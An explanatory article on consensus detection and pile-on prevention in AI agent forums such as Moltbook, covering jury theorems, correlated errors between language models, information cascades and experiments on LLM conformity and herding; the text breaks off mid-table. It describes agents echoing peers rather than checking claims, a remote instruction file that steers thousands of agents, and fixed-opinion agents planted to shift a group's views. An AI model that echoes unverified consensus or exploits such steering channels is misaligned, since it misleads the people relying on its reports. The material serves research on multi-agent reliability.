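# Consensus Detection and Pile-On Prevention in AI Agent Forums

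## What an agent forum is and how a thread forms

An agent forum is a shared board where AI agents post, reply and sometimes vote, with or without human members. Some are public, and others serve a team of agents with one task. Both kinds eventually produce threads in which nearly every agent agrees, and a reader will want to know whether the agents checked the claim separately or repeated one another. Consensus detection means telling those two cases apart. Pile-on prevention covers the rules that keep agents from crowding into one thread with replies that add little.

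A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The text it takes in at one time is its context, which is the only information it has beyond what it learned in training. A language-model agent is a language model plus software that runs it in a loop. The model writes a command (open this page, run this test, send this message), the software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so if an agent on a forum seems to remember last week, its software has saved notes to a file and reloaded them.

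### One visit, step by step

The best-documented agent forum is Moltbook, a public site that opened in late January 2026. Its agents run mainly on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described how an agent joined at launch. The owner sends the agent a link to a file called skill.md. The file contains the commands for registering, reading, posting and commenting, along with a few lines for the agent to add to its own list of recurring tasks. After that the agent comes back without anyone asking it to, and a visit goes roughly like this:

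1. The agent wakes. OpenClaw has a scheduler, the heartbeat, which fires every 30 minutes by default. Moltbook at first asked for a visit every four hours or more, and Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, date the switch to 30 minutes to 5 February. On other forums a notification, such as a new reply to the agent's post, can do the job of the clock.
2. The agent downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and works through it as a checklist. Since a redesign around 1 March, answering activity on the agent's own posts has come first.
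3. It requests the feed, a list of posts that the site can rank by score. The score comes from other agents' votes.
4. It opens a thread. The software puts the post and its replies into the model's context, next to the owner's standing instructions.
5. The model writes a reply, casts a vote or does nothing, and the software sends the result to the site. Moltbook may first pose a "reverse captcha", a puzzle that a language model solves quickly and a person slowly, before it publishes the text.

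The reply is now in the thread, and the vote may have moved the post up or down the list. So the next agent to wake reads a different text than it would have ten minutes earlier, and may open a different thread. Two agents that wake in the same minute can read the same version and respond without seeing each other's replies. An agent that wakes an hour later reads both. Whether two replies could have influenced each other therefore depends on when each agent fetched the thread, which the time of posting indicates only roughly.

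Every agent that follows heartbeat.md also takes instructions from one file on one server, a second channel that is separate from reading replies. Willison worried that this was a security hole, since whoever controls the site controls the instructions. It also means that thousands of agents can change their behaviour on the same day without having read anything from one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the files with the site's activity and traced several abrupt shifts in posting to changes in the files.

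### Moltbook, its owner and the people behind the accounts

Matt Schlicht, who created Moltbook, wanted his agent to do more than answer his email. According to Fortune (2026), he and the agent coded a site where bots could interact when they weren't working on tasks. The design copies Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comments branch into a tree, votes give each post a score, and agents collect karma and follow one another. Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying the site. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

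The site is large, but most of its accounts are silent. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), De Marzo, Marin and Garcia collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, written by some 185,000 active agents between the launch and 6 October 2026. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than a factor of ten. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) that the site's own counter showed 2.92 million registered agents at the start of October, of which 214,000 had a verified link to a human. The share of posts written by the ten busiest accounts rose from 6% in Exame's sample from the launch period to 52% in its sample from June to September.

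Nobody knows how many of these accounts people direct, though every owner has some influence. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation and risk on Moltbook, describes the configuration files in which an owner sets an agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules. Some owners leave their agents much more freedom than others. An owner can also dictate a post outright. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that the site does not check for this, so an outside observer cannot tell an autonomous agent from one under direction, or from a person using an agent's account.

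In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. An agent on a heartbeat should post at even intervals, and a person who prompts it at odd moments should make those intervals irregular. For each author, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts in roughly the first fourteen days, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1.0, which Li counts as human-influenced. A 44-hour shutdown gave the method some support, because authors with irregular timing dominated the first hours after the restart.

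The measure looks less reliable next to other data. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the hundred most active accounts still running in March and found irregular timing in 99 of them, with median gaps under four minutes. The busiest account had a median gap of about a hundredth of a second, which is too fast for a person to type. The study counted comments as well as posts, while Li used only posts, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Exame described the opposite problem: accounts that post exactly every three minutes are surely automatic, but their owners may still have chosen the goals and subjects. Since timing alone can't show whether a person influenced an account, Li's percentages are best read as a sign that human influence was widespread, not as an exact count.

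Counts of the owners also disagree. De Marzo and colleagues cite the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered accounts, or about 88 accounts each. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 106,916 X accounts that owners had linked to agent profiles. They found that all but eight of these controlled a single agent, and concluded that nobody was running agents in bulk. That conclusion seems too strong, because the two counts cover different accounts over different periods, one person can hold several X accounts, and Li found four Moltbook accounts that had produced 32% of all comments with sub-second coordination. Several accounts in a thread may therefore belong to the same owner.

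### Working forums

A working forum is a board that an operator gives to agents with a shared task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one where 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, coordinated a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 used a forum to share results while looking for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

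These boards differ from Moltbook in ways that affect how reliable agreement is. The operator knows which agents are present and can decide what each one sees and when. Threads usually concern a question of fact, such as whether a bug is real. But the agents often run on the same model with nearly identical instructions, and Anthropic's researchers found that agents with similar models, context and surrounding software tend to act alike and make the same bad decisions. The owners of Moltbook's agents are more varied, but many of its threads contain no testable claim. Applying results from one setting to the other therefore requires some care.

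### A constructed example: the twelve-reply thread

In this invented example, an agent on a working forum posts that a new version of a software library (a package of code that other programs use) corrupts dates, but it has not tested this. Twelve agents each reply once.

| Replies | Stance on the claim | What the replies rest on |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | for | the opening post or earlier replies |
| 2 | for | one test each, both on copies of the same machine image |
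| 1 (the twelfth) | against | a test on a different system, which found no fault |

A machine image is a snapshot of a computer's whole disk, including its operating system and settings. Copies made from one image start out identical.

### Terms, and what each is easily confused with

A *thread* is an opening post together with all the replies to it and to one another. The feed lists posts from many threads, and an agent can see a headline and a score there without reading any of the discussion.

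A *stance* is a reply's position on a stated claim. It can be for, against or neither, as with the question "Which time zone?" Tone is a poor guide to stance. For example, "Great catch, though it works fine here" is warm but takes a stance against the claim. Upvotes are also ambiguous, because an agent may upvote a post it finds interesting but doesn't believe.

*Convergence* is a fall over time in the spread of stances, whatever its cause, and *consensus* is the state in which nearly all participants state the same position. Detecting convergence therefore takes observations from at least two points in time, while consensus can be detected from one. The twelve-reply thread has a consensus if eleven out of twelve counts as nearly all, which it does at a threshold of 90% but not at 95%. The thread shows no convergence, because the first eleven replies all agreed and the twelfth slightly increased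 the spread. No agent posted one stance and later another. Some of the nine agents may well have changed their minds while reading, before they posted, but the board would not show this.

Neither word implies a mistake. If the eleven agreeing agents had each tested the library on a separately built system and seen corrupted dates, the tally of stances would be the same, and the consensus would be sound. *Premature consensus* is consensus reached before the claim has had the checks it needs. How many it needs depends on the claim and on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

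An *independent check* is a test of a claim that does not rely on other participants' verdicts or share errors with their tests. People tend to forget the second condition. Suppose both agents who tested on the shared image ran their own code and ignored everyone else's conclusions. They meet the first condition, but if the image has a broken time-zone setting, both tests will show corrupted dates whether or not the library is at fault. Together they provide little more evidence than one check. The twelfth agent's test does not share that weakness, so the independent checks are closer to one against one, even though the stances in the thread are eleven to one.

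The twelfth agent could still be wrong. The new version might corrupt dates only under the settings on the image, in which case all three tests were accurate and the opening claim was too broad. Running the old version on the same image would help, because corrupted dates there too would suggest that the image is the cause. Running the new version on a third, unrelated system would also help, but another agreeing reply that only cites the earlier ones would not.

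An *echo* is a reply that agrees and rests only on what the thread already says. The thread has nine echoes. The two agents with the shared image also agreed, but their replies are not echoes because they brought test results from outside the thread, even though their evidence overlaps. A reply would also not be an echo if its author agreed because it had found the bug in the library's public list of known faults. An echo can be true, and its author might have given the same answer alone. If the author changed its answer towards the others' answers only because it saw them, the reply is also a case of *conformity*. Readers can seldom tell this from the reply's text, because an agent that writes "confirmed" may have run a careful test without mentioning it, or may have run no test at all.

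A *pile-on* is many agents replying to one thread or target in a short time while adding little that is new. A busy thread isn't necessarily a pile-on. If forty agents post within ten minutes and each reports a result from a different operating system, every reply is useful. The nine echoes among the twelve replies about the library would be a small pile-on if all twelve replies arrived within ten minutes, but ordinary redundancy if they arrived over two weeks. Agents can also pile on without agreeing, by crowding into a thread to repeat the same two opposing arguments while their stances stay evenly split throughout.

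## How much evidence agreement among agents carries

In the thread about the software library, eleven replies supported the claim and one opposed it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often each agent is right and how often the agents make the same mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave the classic treatment of this problem in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

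A group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet's theorem has two premises, set out here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, an entry by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- Independence: knowing that one voter is right or wrong gives no information about whether another is.

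If both premises hold, a majority is right more often than a single voter. As the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), the majority's chance of being right rises and approaches 100%.

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such agents, the majority is right about 92% of the time. The majority is more accurate than a single agent because the agents make mistakes at different times, so those who are right usually outvote those who are wrong.

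If agents are wrong more often than they are right, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. When each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time in a group of three and 25% in a group of eleven, and in a very large group it is almost certain to be wrong. Adding weaker agents can also reduce accuracy when every agent is right more often than not. If an agent that is right 90% of the time votes with two that are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

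Extra voters may add nothing if they are not independent. For example, eleven agents whose answers always coincide are exactly as reliable as one of them. Most real groups fall between that extreme and full independence. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991), a working paper that became a journal article in 1992, addresses these cases. According to Kaniovski's summary of the 1992 result, both of Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average of the positive correlations between voters stays below an upper bound. A majority vote can therefore tolerate a little dependence, but strong dependence can ruin it, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors may even make the majority less reliable than a single voter.

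### Three sources of dependence

Votes can be dependent even when no voter influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but anything that affected several of them beforehand still links their answers. On an agent forum, dependence can come from copying, a shared source or a shared build.

Copying means that an agent reads a verdict in the thread and adopts it. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter with the same title as their encyclopedia entry, describe a simple model of this, in which each voter follows one opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. A huge group still gets the right answer if the probability of following is below 1 − 1/(2p). For agents that are right 70% of the time, that limit is about 29%. If the opening post acts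 as the leader and more than 29% of the other agents copy it, the majority goes wrong whenever the opening post does, and a thread with thousands of replies is only as reliable as its first message. (Agents can also copy a run of earlier replies rather than one leader, which is the cascade model.)

Agents that never communicate can still depend on the same source. If twenty agents look up the same page of documentation and the page is wrong, they'll probably all be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Each juror may think carefully and alone, but nearly all of them will convict, and adding more jurors won't correct the error.

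Agents share a build when they run on the same model, follow the same prompt or use the same tool. Two such agents can read different documents and still make the same mistake. The two tests on copies of one machine image are an example of a shared build.

Agents on the same model are not independent even when they cannot read one another's posts. Hiding the thread from them prevents copying, which is only one of the three problems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists two separate failure modes: "monoculture collapse", where agents on similar models fail on the same inputs, and "conformity bias", where agents reinforce one another's errors.

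*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) shows that copying can add to the agreement produced by whatever agents already share. After a team of agents had failed at a task, each member voted privately on which component was to blame. When the agents assessed the session separately before voting, the result beat a single outside evaluator in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When they first read one another's assessments, they tended to blame the same component, often the wrong one. The models and failed sessions were the same in both conditions, so sharing the assessments made the result worse.

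Holding the common causes fixed may make the agents' errors independent, as the theorem requires, but it can violate the theorem's competence premise. If every agent has read the same misleading page, their other mistakes may well be independent, but each agent is wrong more often than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. They replace Condorcet's competence premise with a weaker one, which requires only that favourable circumstances be at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. Larger groups still do better under this premise, but their reliability levels off. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the ceiling is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. If a shared machine image has an 80% chance of being sound and otherwise misleads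 every test, even a thousand tests on it will together be only about 80% reliable.

### The effective number of checks

A standard formula turns dependence into a count. If n verdicts have an average correlation r between their errors, they carry about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

fully independent verdicts. This is the effective number of checks. The correlation is 0 if one agent's mistakes give no information about another's, and 1 if both agents fail on exactly the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from Leslie Kish's work of 1965.

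The derivation compares how much the share of correct verdicts varies from question to question when verdicts are independent and when they are correlated. Each verdict scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of the average score is p(1 − p)/m for m independent verdicts and p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n for n correlated ones. The second expression follows from the variance that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives for the number of correct votes. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

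Eleven replies with a correlation of r = 0.1 carry as much evidence as 5.5 independent checks. At r = 0.5, they carry as much as about 1.8. Even a hundred replies at r = 0.5 carry slightly less than 2 checks' worth of evidence, because the equivalent number of independent checks cannot exceed 1/r. Beyond a handful of agents, lowering the correlation helps far more than adding replies.

The formula is hard to apply to a thread about one claim, because estimating r takes many questions with known answers. A reader has to borrow r from tests of similar agents. Because r is an average, it can also be misleading. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that when errors concentrate in a small group of models, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that an average over all votes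 misses the close ones, where a single further check could change the outcome. The effective number also doesn't account for how accurate the models are. In one of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a mix of eleven strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.8 and three strong models had 1.4, yet the majority of the three was right slightly more often (93.3% against 91.5%).

### The twelve-reply thread as odds

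The jury theorem gives the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right, but a reader of the thread has already seen the votes and wants to know how likely the claim is given those votes.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the library corrupts dates, and each reply is an independent verdict that is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A reply in favour is then 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3. A reply against divides them by 7/3. Eleven replies in favour and one against therefore raise the odds to (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

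Only the margin of ten matters in this calculation. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) expresses the same result as a probability, 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where q is 1 − p and d is the margin. A vote of 55 to 45 would therefore support the claim as strongly as a vote of 10 to 0. This equivalence holds only if every vote is independent.

If we count checks instead of replies, the nine echoes don't change the odds, because they brought nothing from outside the thread. The two tests on one image count as a single check and multiply the odds by 7/3. The twelfth agent's test divides them by 7/3, which brings them back to even.

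That count involves two judgement calls. An echo may carry a little information if agents seldom echo claims they find implausible, though a reader would need to know how often they echo false ones. The two tests on one image count as exactly one check only if their errors coincide completely. If their errors correlate at r = 0.5, they count as 1.3 checks under the formula, which would put the odds at roughly 4 to 3 in favour of the claim. Even if all eleven agreeing agents had run their own tests, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce them to 1.8 checks against one, or odds of only about 2 to 1. These last figures are rough, since the effective number matches the variance of the votes and not the whole distribution, but they are so far below 4,800 to 1 that the roughness hardly matters.

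### How often models make the same choice or the same mistake

Agents running on the same model can act alike before they communicate. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment, thirty agents on the same model started at the same moment to build a game together, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", and this happened in more than one run. Agents in another group were each asked to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which computes realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

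Copying can't easily explain why a title recurs from one run to another. But these observations are of choices, such as branch names, that are neither right nor wrong, so they can't be used to estimate r. Anthropic also expects agents in the wild to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models.

Agreement between agents running different models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong option. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figure was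 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a still higher figure, with models that failed a question picking the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

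Other researchers have measured r directly. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' forecasts on 568 questions.

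| Source | Models | Average correlation r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | nine, from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the formula) |

The row for the three leading models from different companies probably matters most for current forums. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Leading models from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models, with an average correlation of 0.42 against 0.40. The difficulty of the questions did not explain the pattern on this dataset, at least as measured by where the smaller models failed.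 On a second dataset, about safety, the three models were right 71% of the time on average but their majority was right only 68% of the time, the reversal that *Bridging Dependence* warns of.

Unanimous agreement was still some evidence of a correct answer. Kohli's nine models were right on 90.9% of the 319 sentence pairs where they all agreed, compared with 72% for the panel's majority over all 1,000 pairs. Nine equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Even so, the human annotators were much less alike than the models, with an effective number of 5.8 on the same task.

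The forecasting figure needs more caution because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises r regardless of what the models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the usual range among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. This suggests that surprise doesn't fully explain the figure, but the human range comes from a separate study.

A second agent on the same model can still add evidence, and it seems to add more when it works from different material. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from one model with different random seeds. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. But *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that used one model to identify members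 of the public among speakers at council meetings. Each received its input in a different form, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one of them.

### Two hard cases

Suppose two agents run the same test with the same tool, without reading each other's replies. The tool has a 20% chance of being broken, in which case it always reports corrupted dates. If it is sound, an agent using it gets the right result 90% of the time. A first report of corruption multiplies the odds that the dates are corrupted by 3.3. A second report from the same tool raises the total factor only to 4.1, whereas one from a separately built tool with the same failure rates would raise it to 10.8. Repeating the test with the same tool adds a little evidence because it guards against slips such as a mistyped command, but it doesn't guard against a broken tool. A third matching report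 from the same tool lowers the factor slightly, to 3.9, because agents using a sound tool would occasionally get a wrong result, so a run of identical reports begins to suggest that the tool is broken.

The other case is an agent that reads the thread and agrees after checking someone else's argument line by line. It relies on the argument rather than the verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that such discussion need not destroy the independence their theorem requires. Shared evidence becomes part of the problem everyone faces, but readers can still make separate mistakes about it, and the discussion may make each of them more competent.

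The value of such a check depends on what the argument rests on. If the claim is a theorem and the post contains a full proof, a reader who verifies every step has tested the claim itself. Suppose instead that the opening post on the software library had quoted a line of code and argued that it shifts every date by an hour. A reader who follows the reasoning has checked the inference but not the quotation. If the poster misquoted the line, that reader and every later reader who relies on the quotation will also be wrong, however careful they are. An agent that opens the library's own file and traces the calculation there avoids that error. It may still miss the same gap in the reasoning as the poster, and is more likely to if it runs on the same model.

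## How early replies decide later ones

Copying builds up one reply at a time, so the order in which agents post can determine a whole thread's conclusion. Two economics papers independently developed models in which people who reason flawlessly can all settle on the wrong answer, even when they collectively have enough information to find the right one: *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992).

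### The cascade model, step by step

Agents judge in turn whether a claim is true, starting from even odds. Each has a private signal, such as the result of its own test, that is right with probability q > 1/2, and the signals' errors are independent. An agent sees every earlier verdict but none of the earlier signals, and it gives the verdict more likely to be right. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own signal.

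1. The first agent has nothing but its signal, so its verdict reveals that signal to everyone after it.
2. If the second agent's signal matches the first verdict, it gives the same verdict. If the signal conflicts, the evidence is tied and the agent goes by its own signal. Either way, its verdict reveals its signal too.
3. Suppose both said "true". The third agent knows of two signals for the claim. Even if its own signal is against, the count is two to one, so it says "true" whatever its signal was. Its verdict therefore tells later agents nothing.
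4. The fourth agent knows of the same two signals and has one of its own, just as the third did, so it also says "true". So does everyone after it. This is a cascade.
5. If the first two disagreed, their signals cancel, and the third agent is in the position of the first. The process starts again with the next pair.

Both agents in a pair are right with probability q² and both are wrong with probability (1 − q)². A split pair only restarts the process, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is

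(1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

At q = 0.7, the chance that a cascade is wrong is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%, however many agents join. That is between the error rates for a majority of five independent agents (16.3%) and a majority of seven (12.6%). A majority of eleven errs about 7.8% of the time. A cascade starts after 3.4 agents on average, and only 1.3% of threads have no cascade after ten agents.

Expressed as odds, the same result shows how misleading a long thread can be. A reader who treated eleven agreeing replies in a row as independent verdicts would raise even odds to about 11,000 to 1. A reader who knows that the agents behave as in this model should count only the lead of two, which gives (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1.

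The 15.5% figure depends on what tied agents do. In the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, they toss a coin, and the same signals then lead to a wrong cascade 24.7% of the time, because the second agent sometimes discards its own evidence and the third can't tell when this has happened. The rule used here comes from Banerjee, who chose his tie-breaking rules to minimise herding, though his agents choose from a continuous range of options instead of two. In his restaurant example, a lead of one is enough. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and common opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private signals for B, but the one with a signal for A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's choice, so common opinion breaks the tie, and everyone ends up at A.

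Even a cascade of a thousand agents reflects a lead of only two signals, so one stronger piece of evidence can end it. Under this model, the twelfth agent in the software library thread would have joined the other eleven if its test had been no better than theirs. At q = 0.7, an agent goes against a cascade only if its own test is right more than 84.5% of the time. If the test is right 90% of the time and everyone knows it, a contrary result moves the odds from 5.4 to 1 for the claim to about 1.7 to 1 against. At those odds, the next agent's own signal can again change its decision.

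A thread also stays correctable if agents post their signals along with their verdicts, such as a test log instead of just "confirmed". *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this research, reports that when everyone can see the signals, the shared evidence keeps growing and the group eventually gets the answer right. But tests take time and computing power, and according to the review, people rely more on others' choices when private information is harder to get. An agent that finds two logs in the thread may decide not to run a third test, and then it has no new signal to post.

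### Where language models depart from the model

The agents in the cascade model are Bayesian. They update their beliefs by the rules of probability and know that everyone else does too, so they recognise that the tenth follower adds no information. Even people don't do this reliably, and in laboratory versions of the game they often break cascades that should last forever. A language model produces its reply from the text in its context, and it may not discount followers or work out which earlier replies each poster had seen.

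Repetition alone can therefore add weight that it would not have in the theory. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2025), models conformed more when more peers gave the same answer and when those peers sounded confident. Order also matters, though less. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues found in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) that two of the thirteen models they tested somewhat favoured titles near the top of a randomly ordered list.

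De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how nine models respond to a majority. Their software showed an agent a shuffled list of the other agents, each with one of two opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. They repeated this for 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political, with a few such as cats against dogs. In almost all cases one formula fitted the probability P that the agent picks the first opinion:

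P = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly the agent follows the others, and the bias h measures how far the model leans towards one opinion or the other.

Unlike a cascade, this response does not switch suddenly at a lead of two. It also depends on the proportions in the group rather than the margin, although the margin is what would matter if the replies were independent. When De Marzo and colleagues varied the group size from 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, so a split of 300 to 200 should affect these models in much the same way as one of 12 to 8.

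Wording also affects the response. With five different introductions to the same list, the curve stayed S-shaped, but β and h changed, in some cases by enough to alter which outcomes a group could get stuck in.

### How a group gets stuck on the side it would not have chosen

With β = 2 and a bias of h = 0.2 toward the first opinion, an agent that sees an evenly split group picks that opinion 69% of the time, so the group will drift toward it. But if more than about 72% of the agents start with the second opinion, the majority force outweighs the bias, and the group moves to about 94% for the second opinion and stays there for a long time. For β = 2, a large enough initial majority can hold the group at the second opinion with any bias up to 0.27. Beyond that, the group always returns to the first opinion.

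De Marzo and colleagues saw this in simulations with 50 agents. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read the current list of answers and answered again, with no memory of its earlier answer. When groups running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards "gender self-identification". When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly every run stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always ended up at renewable energy. Groups running on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender question.

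By their estimate, groups can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. When they tested the formula on 20 random pairs per model, with 95% of the agents starting on the disfavoured side, it correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the favoured side.

Temporarily adding agents with a fixed opinion can have the same effect as a lopsided start. In one experiment, a group of 50 agents adopted the opinion of 35 added agents that never changed theirs, and kept it after those 35 were removed. For some pairs of opinions, fewer than one fixed agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough. On the renewable-energy question, even 225 fixed agents had no lasting effect.

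"Misalignment" here means that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it reaches when it starts evenly split. The opinion need not be false or harmful, and many of the pairs have no right answer. The prompt gave the agents only two short labels and a list of who supported which. An agent that can open a file and run a test has its own evidence to weigh against the majority opinion, so it might follow the others much less. The result carries over to forums better in another respect, because agents respond to the mix of opinions they see. A few accounts that post a lot, like the ten busiest on Moltbook, can therefore look like a majority.

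### Music Lab, with people and with agents

The people or agents in an experiment can also create the early lead themselves. In the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, visitors to an online market could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers ran parallel copies of the market, called worlds. Visitors to the independent world saw no download counts, while visitors to eight others saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The first experiment showed the songs in a random grid, and the second listed them by downloads. Visible counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, and the ranked list strengthened both effects. A fairly weak song could become a hit because it had led early on.

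Hashemi and colleagues adapted the experiment for 13 language models. They had a music generator write 48 new songs, so no model could have seen them in training, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a profile with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent saw all 48 titles, chose exactly four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

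Each model populated 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, with no counts and the titles in random order;
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, with counts shown and the titles in random order;
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, with counts shown and the titles ranked by count.

There were 168,480 agents in total. Strong influence resembles a forum feed ranked by votes, where popularity affects both which items an agent opens and how it judges them.

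The researchers' first measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares a world's recommendations with those of the independent world. It multiplies each song's share in the influence world by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the song's share in the independent world, then sums the results. Identical distributions score 0. If there were only two songs and independent agents split evenly between them, an influence world that split 90 to 10 would score 0.37.

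The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds and all 48 songs. If all eight worlds favored the same unexpected songs to the same degree, divergence would be high but unpredictability would be zero.

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. Mean divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Ranking the titles increased divergence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. The eight ordinary models diverged two to three times as far as the five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times that figure.

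Unpredictability averaged 0.0239 under strong influence and 0.0028 without any. These figures are small because they are spread over 48 songs. Making one strong-influence world match another would require moving about 57% of its recommendations, compared with only 7% for two independent groups of the same size. All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

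Hashemi and colleagues also tested how much the first 30 agents mattered. They correlated each song's share among those 30 with its share among the agents who came later in the same world. For comparison, they correlated the songs' shares in the influence worlds with their shares in the independent world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Population | Weak influence: match with first 30 | Weak influence: match with independent world | Strong influence: match with first 30 | Strong influence: match with independent world |
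|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
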